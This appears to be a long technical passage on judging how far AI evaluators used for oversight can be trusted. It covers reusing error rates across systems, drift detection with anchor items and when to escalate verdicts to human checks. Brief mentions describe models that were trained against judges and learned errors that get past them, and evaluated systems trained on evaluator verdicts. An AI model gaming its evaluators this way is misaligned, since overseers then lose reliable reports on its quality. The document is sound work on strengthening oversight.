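An unchanged evaluator can do much worse on a different system's outputs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Youden's J on biology was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was especially poor at flagging Gemma 3's wrong answers. The gap was similar for a second judge, Mistral Large (0.09 and 0.38). On maths, Gemma 4's J was almost the same for both models (0.64 and 0.67), so a check on maths alone would not have revealed the gap on biology.

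An overseer who measures a judge's error rates on one system and applies them to another can rank the two systems in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 at biology, but when Fiedler corrected the judge's tallies for both models with one shared set of error rates, Gemma 3 appeared to be 21.8 points behind, with a 95% interval from 11.7 to 34.1 points behind. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any mismatch in the rates by 1/J, which is about 2 when J is 0.53 and about 5.5 when J is 0.18. Using separate rates for each model widened the interval enough to include the true difference, but it then ran from 64 points behind to 35 ahead.

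Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. A difference near zero is necessary for reusing the rates but doesn't prove that reuse is safe. On maths, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were practically equal, yet the shared rates still put Gemma 3 between 1.0 and 10.6 points behind. The check is also weak on a short record. The running record is compatible with a J from about 0.28 to 0.96, so two records of that length would be unlikely to reveal a gap like the one in biology.

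*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a rule for this check. The overseer first uses labelled outputs to learn how to convert a judge's scores into estimates of true quality. For every new system or period, the overseer labels a small sample and tests whether the estimates are right on average. If they are, the overseer keeps the old conversion; otherwise, the overseer recalibrates or makes no claim about the new system's absolute quality. In an experiment on chatbot responses, with GPT-5 supplying the trusted labels, the conversion passed for three variants of the original system and failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31.

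That was a very large error, and a small sample will often miss smaller ones. Suppose the old accuracy was 0.90 and the overseer checks 20 verdicts on the new system's outputs, treating five or more errors as a failure. An evaluator whose accuracy has dropped to 0.60 fails 95% of the time, but one that has dropped to 0.80 fails only 37% of the time. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence against a very large drop, but it doesn't show that the old rates still hold.

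### Discounting old verdicts

An overseer who thinks the old record is still partly relevant can count each old verdict as a fraction w of a new one. At w = 0.5, 18 right out of 20 counts as 9 out of 10. With s = 2, the next-verdict bounds are then

9/12 = 0.75 and 11/12 = 0.917,

compared with 0.818 and 0.909 at full weight.

Repeated discounting limits how precise a record can become. If the overseer halves the weight of earlier verdicts at each update and checks 20 new ones every time, the record never counts as more than 40 verdicts, so at s = 2 the bounds are always at least 0.048 apart.

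Medical statisticians use the same method to include data from earlier trials. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen's power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to the power w, which for right and wrong verdicts means multiplying both counts by w. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets this as adding w × n old patients to the new trial, where n is the number of patients in the old one. The method also works for likelihood-ratio regions, where raising the relative likelihood to the power w has the same effect as lowering the threshold from α to α^(1/w). At w = 0.5, the usual threshold of 0.147 becomes 0.022, and the region for the running record widens from 0.72–0.98 to 0.63–0.99.

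Choosing w is the hard part. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* repeats its analysis with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 to see how much the choice matters. An overseer who works with sets can keep a range of weights and report the lowest and highest bounds. The table shows the result at s = 2 when the old record is 18 right out of 20 and the new version has ten checked verdicts.

| New verdicts | Old record dropped | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | All weights from 0.25 to 1 |
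|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 right | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| 6 of 10 right | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.81 |

The range of weights gives wider bounds when the new verdicts conflict with the old ones, much as Walter and Coolen's range of strengths did when a record conflicted with the experts' opinions. The lower end of the range has to be above zero. If the range includes zero, the bounds always contain the interval from the new verdicts alone, so the old record can never make them narrower than that interval.

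Ten new verdicts give little evidence for choosing how much weight the old record should get. With a uniform initial prior, 9 right out of 10 is only 3.5 times as probable if the old record gets full weight as if it gets none. A result of 6 out of 10 favours giving it no weight, but only by a factor of 2.

Longer records don't fully solve this. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that if the weight on the old record has its own prior, the data can drive the weight to zero but never to one. Even when two long records agree exactly, the new one is at most about 1.4 times as probable under full weight as under half weight. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) offers a formula that gives full weight to fully compatible records, but an overseer with twenty old verdicts and ten new ones can't establish that they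 are compatible.

Discounting also keeps the set centred on the old record, so it allows for a new version that is somewhat better or worse, but hardly for one that is much worse. At w = 0.5 the lower bound is still 0.75, and an evaluator like the new Mistral version could be far below that.

### Replaying old cases

When the evaluator changes, the overseer can often avoid discounting the old record. If the 20 outputs and their trusted labels are still available, the new version can judge the same outputs again, which produces a fresh record of 20 checked verdicts with only 20 calls. The new record is fair only if the developer hasn't tuned the new version on those outputs.

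Replay is useful even for outputs that nobody has labelled, because the overseer can count how often the two versions disagree. As with wrong labels, only the cases of disagreement can change the accuracy. If they make up a share d of all cases,

old accuracy − d ≤ new accuracy ≤ old accuracy + d.

At a disagreement rate of 6%, the running record's next-verdict bounds widen from 0.818–0.909 to about 0.76–0.97. At 33%, the rate between the two GPT versions on the pool of proposals, they would widen to 0.49–1, and the old record would be almost useless.

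The rate d also has sampling error. If 60 of 1,000 replayed outputs get different verdicts, the true rate could be nearly 0.08. If the evaluator's verdicts vary from run to run, some will differ on replay even without an update, which widens the bounds without any real change in accuracy.

A low overall rate of disagreement between versions can hide a large change in sensitivity. If one output in ten is flawed, disagreements on 6% of all outputs could cover 60% of the flawed ones, so sensitivity could fall by as much as 0.60. To check, the overseer needs to label only the outputs on which the versions disagree. Suppose the new version is right on 40 of the 60 and the old version on 20. Accuracy over the thousand outputs has then risen by exactly 2 percentage points, and the same 60 labels show how many additional flaws the new version caught or missed.

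None of this helps with a new evaluated system, because the replayed outputs all come from the old one.

### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Overseers may be tempted to assume that an update is at least as good as the version it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what this assumption is worth for safety-critical software. The assessor states a probability c that the new version fails no more often than the old one. In the worst case, the new version is exactly as good as the old with probability c and always fails otherwise. If the old evaluator's accuracy was θ, the lower probability that the new one's next verdict is right is therefore

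c × θ.

With θ = 0.9 and c = 0.9, cθ is 0.81. Epsilon-contamination with ε = 1 − c also gives cθ as the lower bound.

Even an overseer who is certain that the new version is better can't simply use the old version's distribution as a prior for it. Suppose the old version's miss rate was either 1% or 10%, with equal probability, and the new version then catches 50 flaws in a row. With the old distribution as the prior, the new version's expected miss rate is now 1.1%, because a 10% miss rate would almost certainly have produced at least one miss. But the new version may have improved from 10% to 3.5%, and 50 tests could easily fail to reveal a miss rate that low. Replacing 10% with 3.5% in the prior raises the expected miss rate to 1.5%. Littlewood and colleagues found that, in general, using the old distribution as the prior is optimistic.

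Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, combine failure-free records from both settings and use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case. Their example is a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor must supply three judgements: 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000, 80% confidence of the same in summer, and 90% confidence that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report a confidence of 0.844 that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 0.899, and they estimate that the winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

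The reported figures seem too high for a worst case, because another prior satisfies all three judgements and gives only 0.83 and 0.85. That prior includes a 10% chance that the car is perfect in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 summer scenarios. A flawless winter record makes this possibility more credible. After 10,000 winter scenarios, confidence in the summer claim falls to 0.76, which is lower than with no winter record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a similar paradox, in which a new version of a car needs far more testing than the old version. The old version's very good record is evidence that it was excellent, but doesn't by itself show that the new version is.

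The argument therefore depends on c, and a high c is hard to defend for AI evaluators. In the five replacements that Zhang and Yang examined, the separation between clean and flawed anchors improved three times and got worse twice, once severely. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but they give little support to a c of 0.9. An overseer who needs a minimum sensitivity also has to argue that sensitivity itself is no worse, because a more lenient version can be more accurate overall by raising fewer false alarms while missing more flaws.

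### Monitoring with anchor items

An evaluator that runs on another company's servers can change without notice. If the evaluated system's scores then fall, the overseer can't tell whether the system got worse or the evaluator got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchor items whose human labels never change. The current evaluator re-scores one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the evaluated system can't affect these items, so if the gap between the evaluator's scores and the human labels shifts, the evaluator has changed.

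The test works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. The stake starts at 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring lasts. Li runs one bet for each scoring criterion and direction of change. With five criteria there are ten bets, so an alarm at 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%. A similar set of bets watches the evaluated system's scores for a fall. Li then applies this rule:

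- If neither alarm goes off, report no change.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, or no more than W items after it, blame the judge.
- Otherwise, blame the system.

Li proves that if only the system has changed, the probability that the rule attributes the change to the judge is at most 10%, whatever the value of W. When the judge has changed, the rule wrongly attributes the change to the system if the system alarm goes off more than W items before the anchor alarm, and the probability of this mistake has no such fixed limit. More anchors, more frequent re-scoring and a larger W all make this mistake less likely.

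Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 chatbot responses or summaries, with a change after item 300, and ran each test 60 times. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring every five items, the rule detected a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and in 50 on summaries. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. It never attributed the switch to a change in the system, but this result was partly guaranteed because the new judge was more lenient and the system alarm reacts only to falling scores.

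A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores, which could set off the alarm for a system change. With W = 300, the rule correctly identified the judge change in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot responses and in all 120 on summaries. With too few anchors, the rule can attribute a judge change to the system, which can be worse than missing the change. When Li simulated a large shift toward harsher scoring with the smaller anchor set and W = 50, the rule attributed the shift to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot responses.

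Li also tried repeating a standard significance test after every new observation, which the paper describes as the industry default. When nothing had changed, this raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams. Each test has a 5% error rate, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows over hundreds of tests. The betting method avoids this problem, but it took a median of 498 items to detect the Gemini switch on chatbot responses, and an overseer would have relied on the changed judge until then.

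Anchors detect only changes in the judge. They would have shown nothing in Fiedler's biology comparison, where the same judge graded answers from a different model. They would also miss the loss of sensitivity that Wang found in judges used for training. Those judges hadn't changed, and frozen anchors contain none of the new errors that the trained models had learned to get past the judges. The system alarm wouldn't help either, since the judges' scores went up.

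The 20 outputs in the running record could serve as anchors, but they are few. Zhang and Yang put the minimum for their audit at about 24, and Li needed many more to detect a subtle change. Twenty would still reveal a collapse, such as the new version passing all five flawed outputs.

### When to start again from nothing

*Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for verifying the safety of driverless cars, takes the strictest position, that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven. This rule is harsh for cars, which by an estimate the paper cites would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. It is often practical for an AI evaluator. When the evaluator is updated, the overseer can discard all the old verdicts, keep the labels and run the new version on the same outputs. When the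 evaluated system is updated, the rule requires a new set of labels, so there is a better case for keeping some of the old record at a reduced weight.

Some changes justify a weight of zero:

- The new evaluator's scores have collapsed, or it disagrees with the old version so often that the replay bounds exclude almost nothing.
- The evaluated system has trained against the evaluator's verdicts.
- A check on the new system's outputs clearly contradicts the old rates.
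- The definition of a flaw has changed, for instance because the developer adopted a new content policy. This also invalidates the trusted labels and any anchors, so there is nothing left to replay.

After a full reset, the next-verdict bounds return to 0 and 1. At s = 2, the new evaluator needs eight correct verdicts in a row to bring the lower bound back to 0.80. If the policy instead uses the lower end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the evaluator needs 17. For a minimum sensitivity of 0.80, all of these verdicts have to be on flawed outputs. If one output in ten is flawed, that means labelling about 80 or 170 outputs.

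## When to accept a verdict and when to escalate it

A policy such as "rely on the evaluator if the lower bound is at least 0.80" is arbitrary until someone shows that 0.80 is good enough. That depends on how common flaws are and on how bad a missed flaw is compared with the effort of a check. Once the overseer has put numbers on these, they can use the credal set to decide whether to accept the verdict on each output or escalate it.

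### The rule for one output

Suppose the evaluator has passed an output. The overseer can accept the verdict, or escalate the output to a check that costs c and always reveals a flaw if there is one. A missed flaw costs M. If the output has a probability p of being flawed, accepting it has an expected cost of p × M, and escalating it costs c. The overseer should therefore accept if

p < c/M.

C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that may decline to classify an input.

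To find p, let b be the base rate, the share of flawed outputs in the stream. A share b × (1 − sensitivity) of all outputs is flawed but passes, and a share (1 − b) × specificity is sound and passes. So

p = b(1 − sensitivity) / [b(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − b) × specificity].

A lower sensitivity raises p because more flawed outputs pass, and a lower specificity raises it because fewer sound outputs pass. If the set allows every combination of the two rates, p is highest when both rates are at their lowest values and lowest when both are at their highest. If the overseer knows the base rate, p for each member of the set depends only on that member's average sensitivity and average specificity, so the next-verdict bounds are the right ones to use here.

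### The running record

Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed, a perfect human check costs 1 and a missed flaw costs 20. The threshold is then 1/20, or 0.05. Without an evaluator, p would be 0.10 and the overseer would check everything. After a pass, the observed rates of 0.80 and 0.93 give

p = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.84) = 0.023,

so the overseer would accept. (After a flag, the probability of a flaw is 0.57 on the observed rates and at least 0.26 at s = 2, so the overseer would not let a flagged output through unchecked.)

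The table shows how the answer after a pass changes with the construction. The Dirichlet rows model the flawed and the sound outputs separately, each with the stated s. The last column gives the decision of an overseer who accepts only if the whole range is below 0.05.

| Treatment of the two rates | Probability that a passed output is flawed | Highest expected cost of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
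| Observed rates | 0.023 | 0.47 | Accept |
| A uniform prior on each | 0.035 | 0.69 | Accept |
| Dirichlet model, s = 1 | 0.019 to 0.041 | 0.81 | Accept |
| Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.017 to 0.055 | 1.09 | Escalate |
| Contaminated future cases, ε = 0.1 | 0.021 to 0.036 | 0.71 | Accept |
| Any rates inside the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals | 0.001 to 0.105 | 2.09 | Escalate |

Under the most pessimistic members at s = 2, the next flawed output has a 3/7 chance of passing and the next sound one has a 14/17 chance. Most of the increase in p comes from the 3/7, which depends on only five flawed outputs. If the specificity stayed at 14/15, the upper end of p would be 0.049, just under the threshold.

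The decision changes between the two values of s that Bernard recommends. For any given s, the upper end comes from a miss rate of (1 + s)/(5 + s) and a specificity of 14/(15 + s). The upper end reaches 0.05 when s is about 1.65.

A record twice as long with the same proportions would settle the matter. If the evaluator had flagged 8 of 10 flawed outputs and passed 28 of 30 sound ones, the range at s = 2 would be 0.019 to 0.041, the same as the range at s = 1 on the original record. With the proportions fixed, the bounds depend only on s relative to the counts, so doubling the record also doubles the flip point, to about 3.3.

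The base rate and how bad a missed flaw is relative to a check matter as much as s. On the observed rates, the overseer would accept as long as a missed flaw is less than 43 times as bad as a check. That limit falls to about 24 at s = 1 and about 18 at s = 2. Few overseers know this ratio precisely enough to tell 18 from 20. With a base rate of 9% instead of 10%, the upper end at s = 2 would be 0.049 and the overseer would accept. If the base rate could be as high as 15%, the upper end would be 0.063 even at s = 1.

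Reading p directly off the record, instead of using the formula, gives a figure that is too high for the stream, because a quarter of the outputs in the record are flawed, compared with a tenth of those in the stream. One of the 15 passed outputs in the record was flawed, so p would be 0.067 and an overseer would escalate.

The check may also be imperfect. If it finds only a share h of the flaws, the expected loss from escalating is c plus the expected loss from the flaws it misses. The threshold then rises to c/(hM), because a check that misses more flaws is less worth running. With h = 0.8 the threshold is 0.0625, and the overseer would accept even at s = 2.

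Escalated passes also add to the evidence. Suppose the overseer escalates the next 80 passes and two turn out to be flawed. Applying the Dirichlet model directly to these passes at s = 2 gives an upper probability of 4/82, or 0.049, so the overseer could stop checking. This requires no estimate of the base rate. Doubling the original record by finding five more flawed outputs would take about 50 labels at a base rate of 10%. That is fewer than 80, but those labels would be extra work, while a cautious overseer was going to check the passes anyway.

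### When the range straddles the threshold

At s = 2, accepting is better under some members of the credal set and escalating is better under others. Imprecise probability has several decision rules for this situation. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them on six bets on one coin toss, where the probability of heads is known only to lie between 0.28 and 0.70.

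| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Range of expected gain | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | The same three, and gamma-maximax |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
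| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest minimum expected result, here bet 5, and gamma-maximax picks the one with the highest maximum, here bet 2. Maximality drops an option only if some other option is better under every member of the set, so it drops bet 6, which bet 1 beats at every probability in the range. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one member. Interval dominance is the most permissive and drops an option only if its whole range of expected results lies below another's. When the set has only one member, E-admissibility and maximality both reduce to ordinary expected utility, as *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes.

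For the passed output at s = 2, accepting has an expected loss between 0.33 and 1.09, and escalating has a loss of 1. The overseer escalates under gamma-maximin, because 1 is lower than the worst case of 1.09, and accepts under gamma-maximax, because the best case of 0.33 is lower than 1. Accepting and escalating are both permissible under maximality and E-admissibility, which always agree when there are only two options.

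A fourth approach, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, using weights the overseer chooses. With equal weights, accepting has a loss of 0.71, and the overseer accepts. Escalating is better only if the worst case gets a weight of about 0.88 or more.

All of these rules have drawbacks, and a case this close shows gamma-maximin's. If the observed rates are right, 860 of a thousand outputs pass and 20 of those are flawed, so the loss is 860 from checking every pass and 400 from accepting them all. If the most pessimistic rates are right, the loss is 784 from checking and 857 from accepting. Checking therefore adds 460 to the loss in the first case and saves only 73 in the second, but that difference doesn't affect gamma-maximin's choice.

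Teddy Seidenfeld, whom Troffaes cites, argued that gamma-maximin has a deeper problem when decisions come in several steps. Suppose two evaluators disagree about an output, and the overseer has no idea which one is better on such cases. Following a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1.5, and a check carries a loss of 1. If a fair coin decides which evaluator to follow, the chance of being wrong is 1/2 under every member of the set, so the expected loss is 0.75 and the overseer follows the coin. But once the overseer hears which evaluator the coin picked, the chance that it is wrong could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst expected loss is now 1.5, so the overseer chooses a check, whichever evaluator was picked. An overseer who foresaw this would accept an extra loss of up to 0.25 to avoid learning the coin's result, and it is hard to defend giving up anything to avoid free information.

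Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this kind of commitment, but they often leave the overseer without an answer. With more than two options, maximality can also keep an option that a random choice between others would always beat on expected gain. In Troffaes's example, it keeps bet 5, which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, although choosing bet 2 with 20% probability and bet 3 otherwise has an expected gain of 2.40 either way. E-admissibility therefore drops bet 5. But someone who can't randomise, perhaps because a regulator wouldn't accept it, may well want bet 5, since none of the three bets that E-admissibility keeps has as high a guaranteed expected gain.

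Hurwicz weighting always gives an answer, but nothing in the record supports any particular weight. With two options, it also reduces the set to a single probability, which the overseer could have chosen without building the set. For example, a weight of 0.5 on the worst case is equivalent to using a probability of 0.036, the midpoint of the range.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* observes that people often choose a decision rule because it is familiar, convenient or quick to compute. That may do little harm when the only options are to accept a pass or escalate it. The expected loss from accepting rises with p, while the loss from a perfect check stays the same. Under gamma-maximin, the overseer therefore accepts only if every member of the set favours accepting. An overseer who uses maximality or E-admissibility, and escalates whenever both options survive, will make the same decisions.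 The rules are more likely to lead to different decisions when the overseer has further options, such as sending the output back for revision or asking a second AI judge.

### Setting a confidence threshold from a few labels

So far we have used the same p for every passed output. Many AI judges report how confident they are in each verdict, so an overseer can accept the confident verdicts and escalate the rest. Estimating a separate p for every level of confidence would take far more labels than a short record contains. The usual approach is to choose one confidence cut-off, but a small sample can easily make a bad cut-off look safe.

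Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no text. It costs about $0.04 per thousand judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In their system, JEV compares two responses in both orders, and its verdict stands if its confidence, averaged over the two orders, reaches a cut-off. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra decides.

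The researchers wanted the cheapest cut-off that would lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything. They compared two ways of choosing it from a labelled sample:

- **Point rule:** take the most permissive cut-off whose loss on the sample is at most two points.
- **Lower-bound rule:** take the most permissive cut-off for which even a pessimistic estimate of the loss, at the one-sided 95% level, is at most two points.

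They drew small samples from 1,850 labelled pairs 2,000 times, chose a cut-off from each sample and tested it on the remaining pairs. Under the point rule, the chosen cut-off lost more than two points in 40 to 50% of the draws, and more labels didn't help. Under the lower-bound rule, this happened in about 5% of draws with about 100 labels. When each of the two benchmarks in the pool got its own cut-off, the share fell to 0.6%.

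The point rule fails so often because it picks the most permissive cut-off that only just meets the limit, so an unlucky sample or a harder stream pushes the loss over the limit. Most of the sampled pairs were also easy, and a cut-off that was safe for them let through errors on the harder pairs. In a related test with another OpenAI model as the fallback, the point rule set its cut-off using 96 pairs, only 32 of them hard, and the system lost 4.8 points on new hard pairs.

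For a live test, Li and colleagues fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to two new sets of difficult pairs, with 100 labels for each. On the first set, a cut-off of 0.90 lost exactly two points of accuracy on the sample and would have passed the point rule. The pessimistic estimate of the loss was 4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule raised the cut-off to 0.95. On the second set, it chose 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time, while the combined system and GPT-6 were each right 90.2% of the time, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.7 points either way. The combined system escalated 74% of the pairs and saved about a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

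This is good evidence that the procedure escalates more when the first judge is weak. But the lower-bound rule relies on a normal approximation, which has the same defect as the Wald interval after a perfect score. If the combined system and GPT-6 do equally well on every pair in the sample, the estimated loss and the observed variation are both zero, so the approximation leaves no room for any loss, even with only 20 pairs. An exact 95% bound would still allow a loss of 2.95 points with 100 such pairs, and it would take 149 pairs to bring that below two points. An overseer with a record as short as the one in the running example should use an exact bound.

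The fallback also makes mistakes. On one hard benchmark, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors, so its h as a check is 0.8. It repeated the other 15, so those would remain wrong at any cut-off for escalation.

### Guaranteed agreement

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use an exact bound. The overseer chooses a target, such as agreeing with most human annotators on at least 90% of the accepted verdicts, and a tolerated chance of missing that target, such as 10%. The method then works through a calibration set of human-labelled pairs:

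1. Start with a very strict confidence cut-off and count how many of the verdicts above it disagree with the humans.
2. Calculate the largest long-run disagreement rate that is still compatible with that count. This is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.
3. If the bound is within the target, loosen the cut-off slightly and repeat.
4. Stop at the first cut-off that fails, and use the last one that passed.

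The method tests the cut-offs in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure, so it needs no further correction for trying many of them.

Jung and colleagues tested this with 500 labelled pairs and 1,000 random splits of the data. They used three judges in sequence, from a small open model to GPT-4, and the system gave no verdict when none was confident enough. They also applied a simple cut-off to GPT-4, the lowest that met the target on the calibration set.

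| Task and target | Method | Splits that met the target | Verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Simple cut-off | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Exact bound | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Simple cut-off | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Exact bound | 91.0% | 63.2% |

The simple cut-off met the target about half the time, much like the point rule in the JEV study. The exact bound met it slightly more than 90% of the time, as guaranteed, and the system accepted about as many verdicts, partly because it used a better measure of confidence. The researchers prompted each judge several times with examples from different human annotators and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed, which halved GPT-4's calibration error.

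However, a short record may not be enough to certify anything. Even if the evaluator agrees with the humans on every accepted verdict, it takes 22 accepted verdicts to certify 90% agreement with a 10% chance of error. After 20 agreements out of 20, the bound still allows a disagreement rate of 10.9%.

The guarantee also concerns overall agreement, which, like accuracy, can be high even for an evaluator that passes everything. An overseer who cares about missed flaws should apply the bound only to passed outputs. To certify that at most 5% of passed outputs are flawed, with the same 10% chance of error, the overseer needs to check 45 of them and find none flawed, or check 77 and find only one flawed.

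The calibration pairs must also come from the same stream as the new cases. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging, but the change was fairly mild. Fiedler's judge would probably have been a harder test, because its error rates on biology answers differed greatly between two models.

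*SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for a single judge. It corrects for the judge's preference bias when measuring uncertainty, and the overseer can adjust one setting to accept fewer verdicts in exchange for a lower certified error rate. The judge needs no retraining, but the method so far works only for choices between two responses, and adapting it to judges that reveal only their answers remains an open problem. *SCOPE* builds on conformal risk control. According to Jung and colleagues, conformal methods often limit the risk only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, which is less reassuring to an overseer who has just one.

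### Ignorance and disagreement

An overseer with a limited budget for expert labels also has to decide which cases to send first. The cases with the most uncertain verdicts are not always the best choice. A verdict can be uncertain because experts disagree about the case, which more labels won't change, or because the judge has too little information about what the experts think, which labels can fix.

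Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with a Dirichlet distribution. The judge predicts how a group of experts would split over the possible labels, and this prediction counts as a certain number of imaginary labels, to which any real labels are added. The priors in the imprecise Dirichlet model work the same way, but here each case has only one prior, and a regression on earlier labels determines its weight.

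Lail tested the idea on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Each pair started with between 0 and 10 of its 100 human labels, and the budget was enough to escalate a tenth of the pairs. Estimation error was the sum of the differences between estimated and true label shares. Escalating the pairs with the highest epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) reduced this error by 15.0, which was 83% more than the 8.2 achieved with the same number of labels by escalating those with the highest total uncertainty. The advantage grew with larger budgets but was absent with smaller ones.

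A much simpler rule, sending the pairs with the fewest labels, removed 14.3 units, which is practically as good. Lail explains that the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs. The regression therefore gave every prediction a weight of about five labels, and the pairs differed almost only in how many labels they already had.

This result is useful for an overseer with credal sets because the cases with the fewest labels also have the widest next-verdict bounds. The experiment gives some support for using width to decide where to collect labels, at least when label counts vary a lot, but not for using it to decide which verdicts to accept. The upper end of the range matters for that decision. If the overseer has good evidence that exactly 20% of a certain type of passed output is flawed, the bounds are narrow, but with a threshold of 0.05 every one of those outputs needs a check.

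Lail's results also give reason to distrust a judge's stated confidence. In a second experiment, the judge predicted the rolls of 500 weighted dice from descriptions. With no information about the weighting, its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. With a strong description, its predictions were almost perfect and its stated confidence was 15. Similarly, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that on tasks of up to 50 steps, AI agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

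JEV's confidence did much better, perhaps because it comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its verdicts. When JEV was at least 90% confident, its error rate was about 2% on ordinary pairs and 6% on a hard benchmark. On another benchmark, that rate was 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately, but 7.9% when the worse answer was. On free text with no reference answer, JEV's confidence averaged 0.91 but was useless for finding its errors. An overseer should therefore check against local labels that confidence predicts errors before using it to decide which verdicts to escalate.

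### Severe losses

The rule p < c/M uses the average cost of a missed flaw. An average of 20 could mean that every missed flaw costs 20, or that 99 in 100 cost nothing and the other costs 2,000. The rule gives the same answer in both cases. So does gamma-maximin, because it uses the worst average cost across the plausible reliabilities, not the worst single outcome.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines a credal set with conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst losses, for instance the worst 5%. The method is gamma-maximin applied only to the part of each loss above a certain level. It becomes ordinary gamma-maximin when the average covers all losses. If the credal set is reduced to its best-fitting member, the method still guards against severe outcomes but relies on a single estimate of how likely they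 are.

They illustrate the difference with a simulated car that can take a long, safe route or a shortcut through three hazardous squares. The shortcut is better on average, but about 27% of drives through it end in a crash. The agents plan from a fixed set of past observations that may include only a few of the hazardous squares. One agent maximises average reward under the best-fitting crash rates and always takes the shortcut. A second uses the same crash rates but tries to avoid severe losses. It still takes the shortcut when the data contain no crash, because its estimated crash rate is then zero. The third uses a likelihood-ratio region for each square and never crashes, however few observations it has.

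The second agent makes the same mistake as an overseer who concludes from five catches out of five that the evaluator never misses. After five safe crossings of a square, a likelihood-ratio region with the usual threshold would still include crash rates up to 0.32.

The third agent is perfectly safe, but it keeps taking the detour after the crash rates are well established, and the detour is worse on average. The experiment shows that caution about severe losses isn't enough without the credal set. It doesn't test whether the credal set would be enough alone, because no agent combines it with the average reward. Löhr and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be, since a rule based on averages can accept a severe risk even when the probabilities are known. For an overseer, this matters most when a single missed flaw could do damage that no number of saved checks would make up for. The average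 cost M is then the wrong summary, and such outputs are better escalated whatever the evaluator's verdict.

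## What the evaluator's tally says about the evaluated system

Many decisions concern a whole system rather than one output. A developer runs the evaluator on thousands of outputs, counts the flags, and approves the system if the count is low enough. Suppose the evaluator in the running example judges 10,000 new outputs and flags 1,200 of them, a flag rate of 12%. The overseer wants to know the failure rate, which is the share of outputs that are actually flawed. The two rates differ because some flags are false alarms and some flawed outputs pass.

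### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The evaluator flags flawed outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and sound ones at its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. So

flag rate = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × false-alarm rate.

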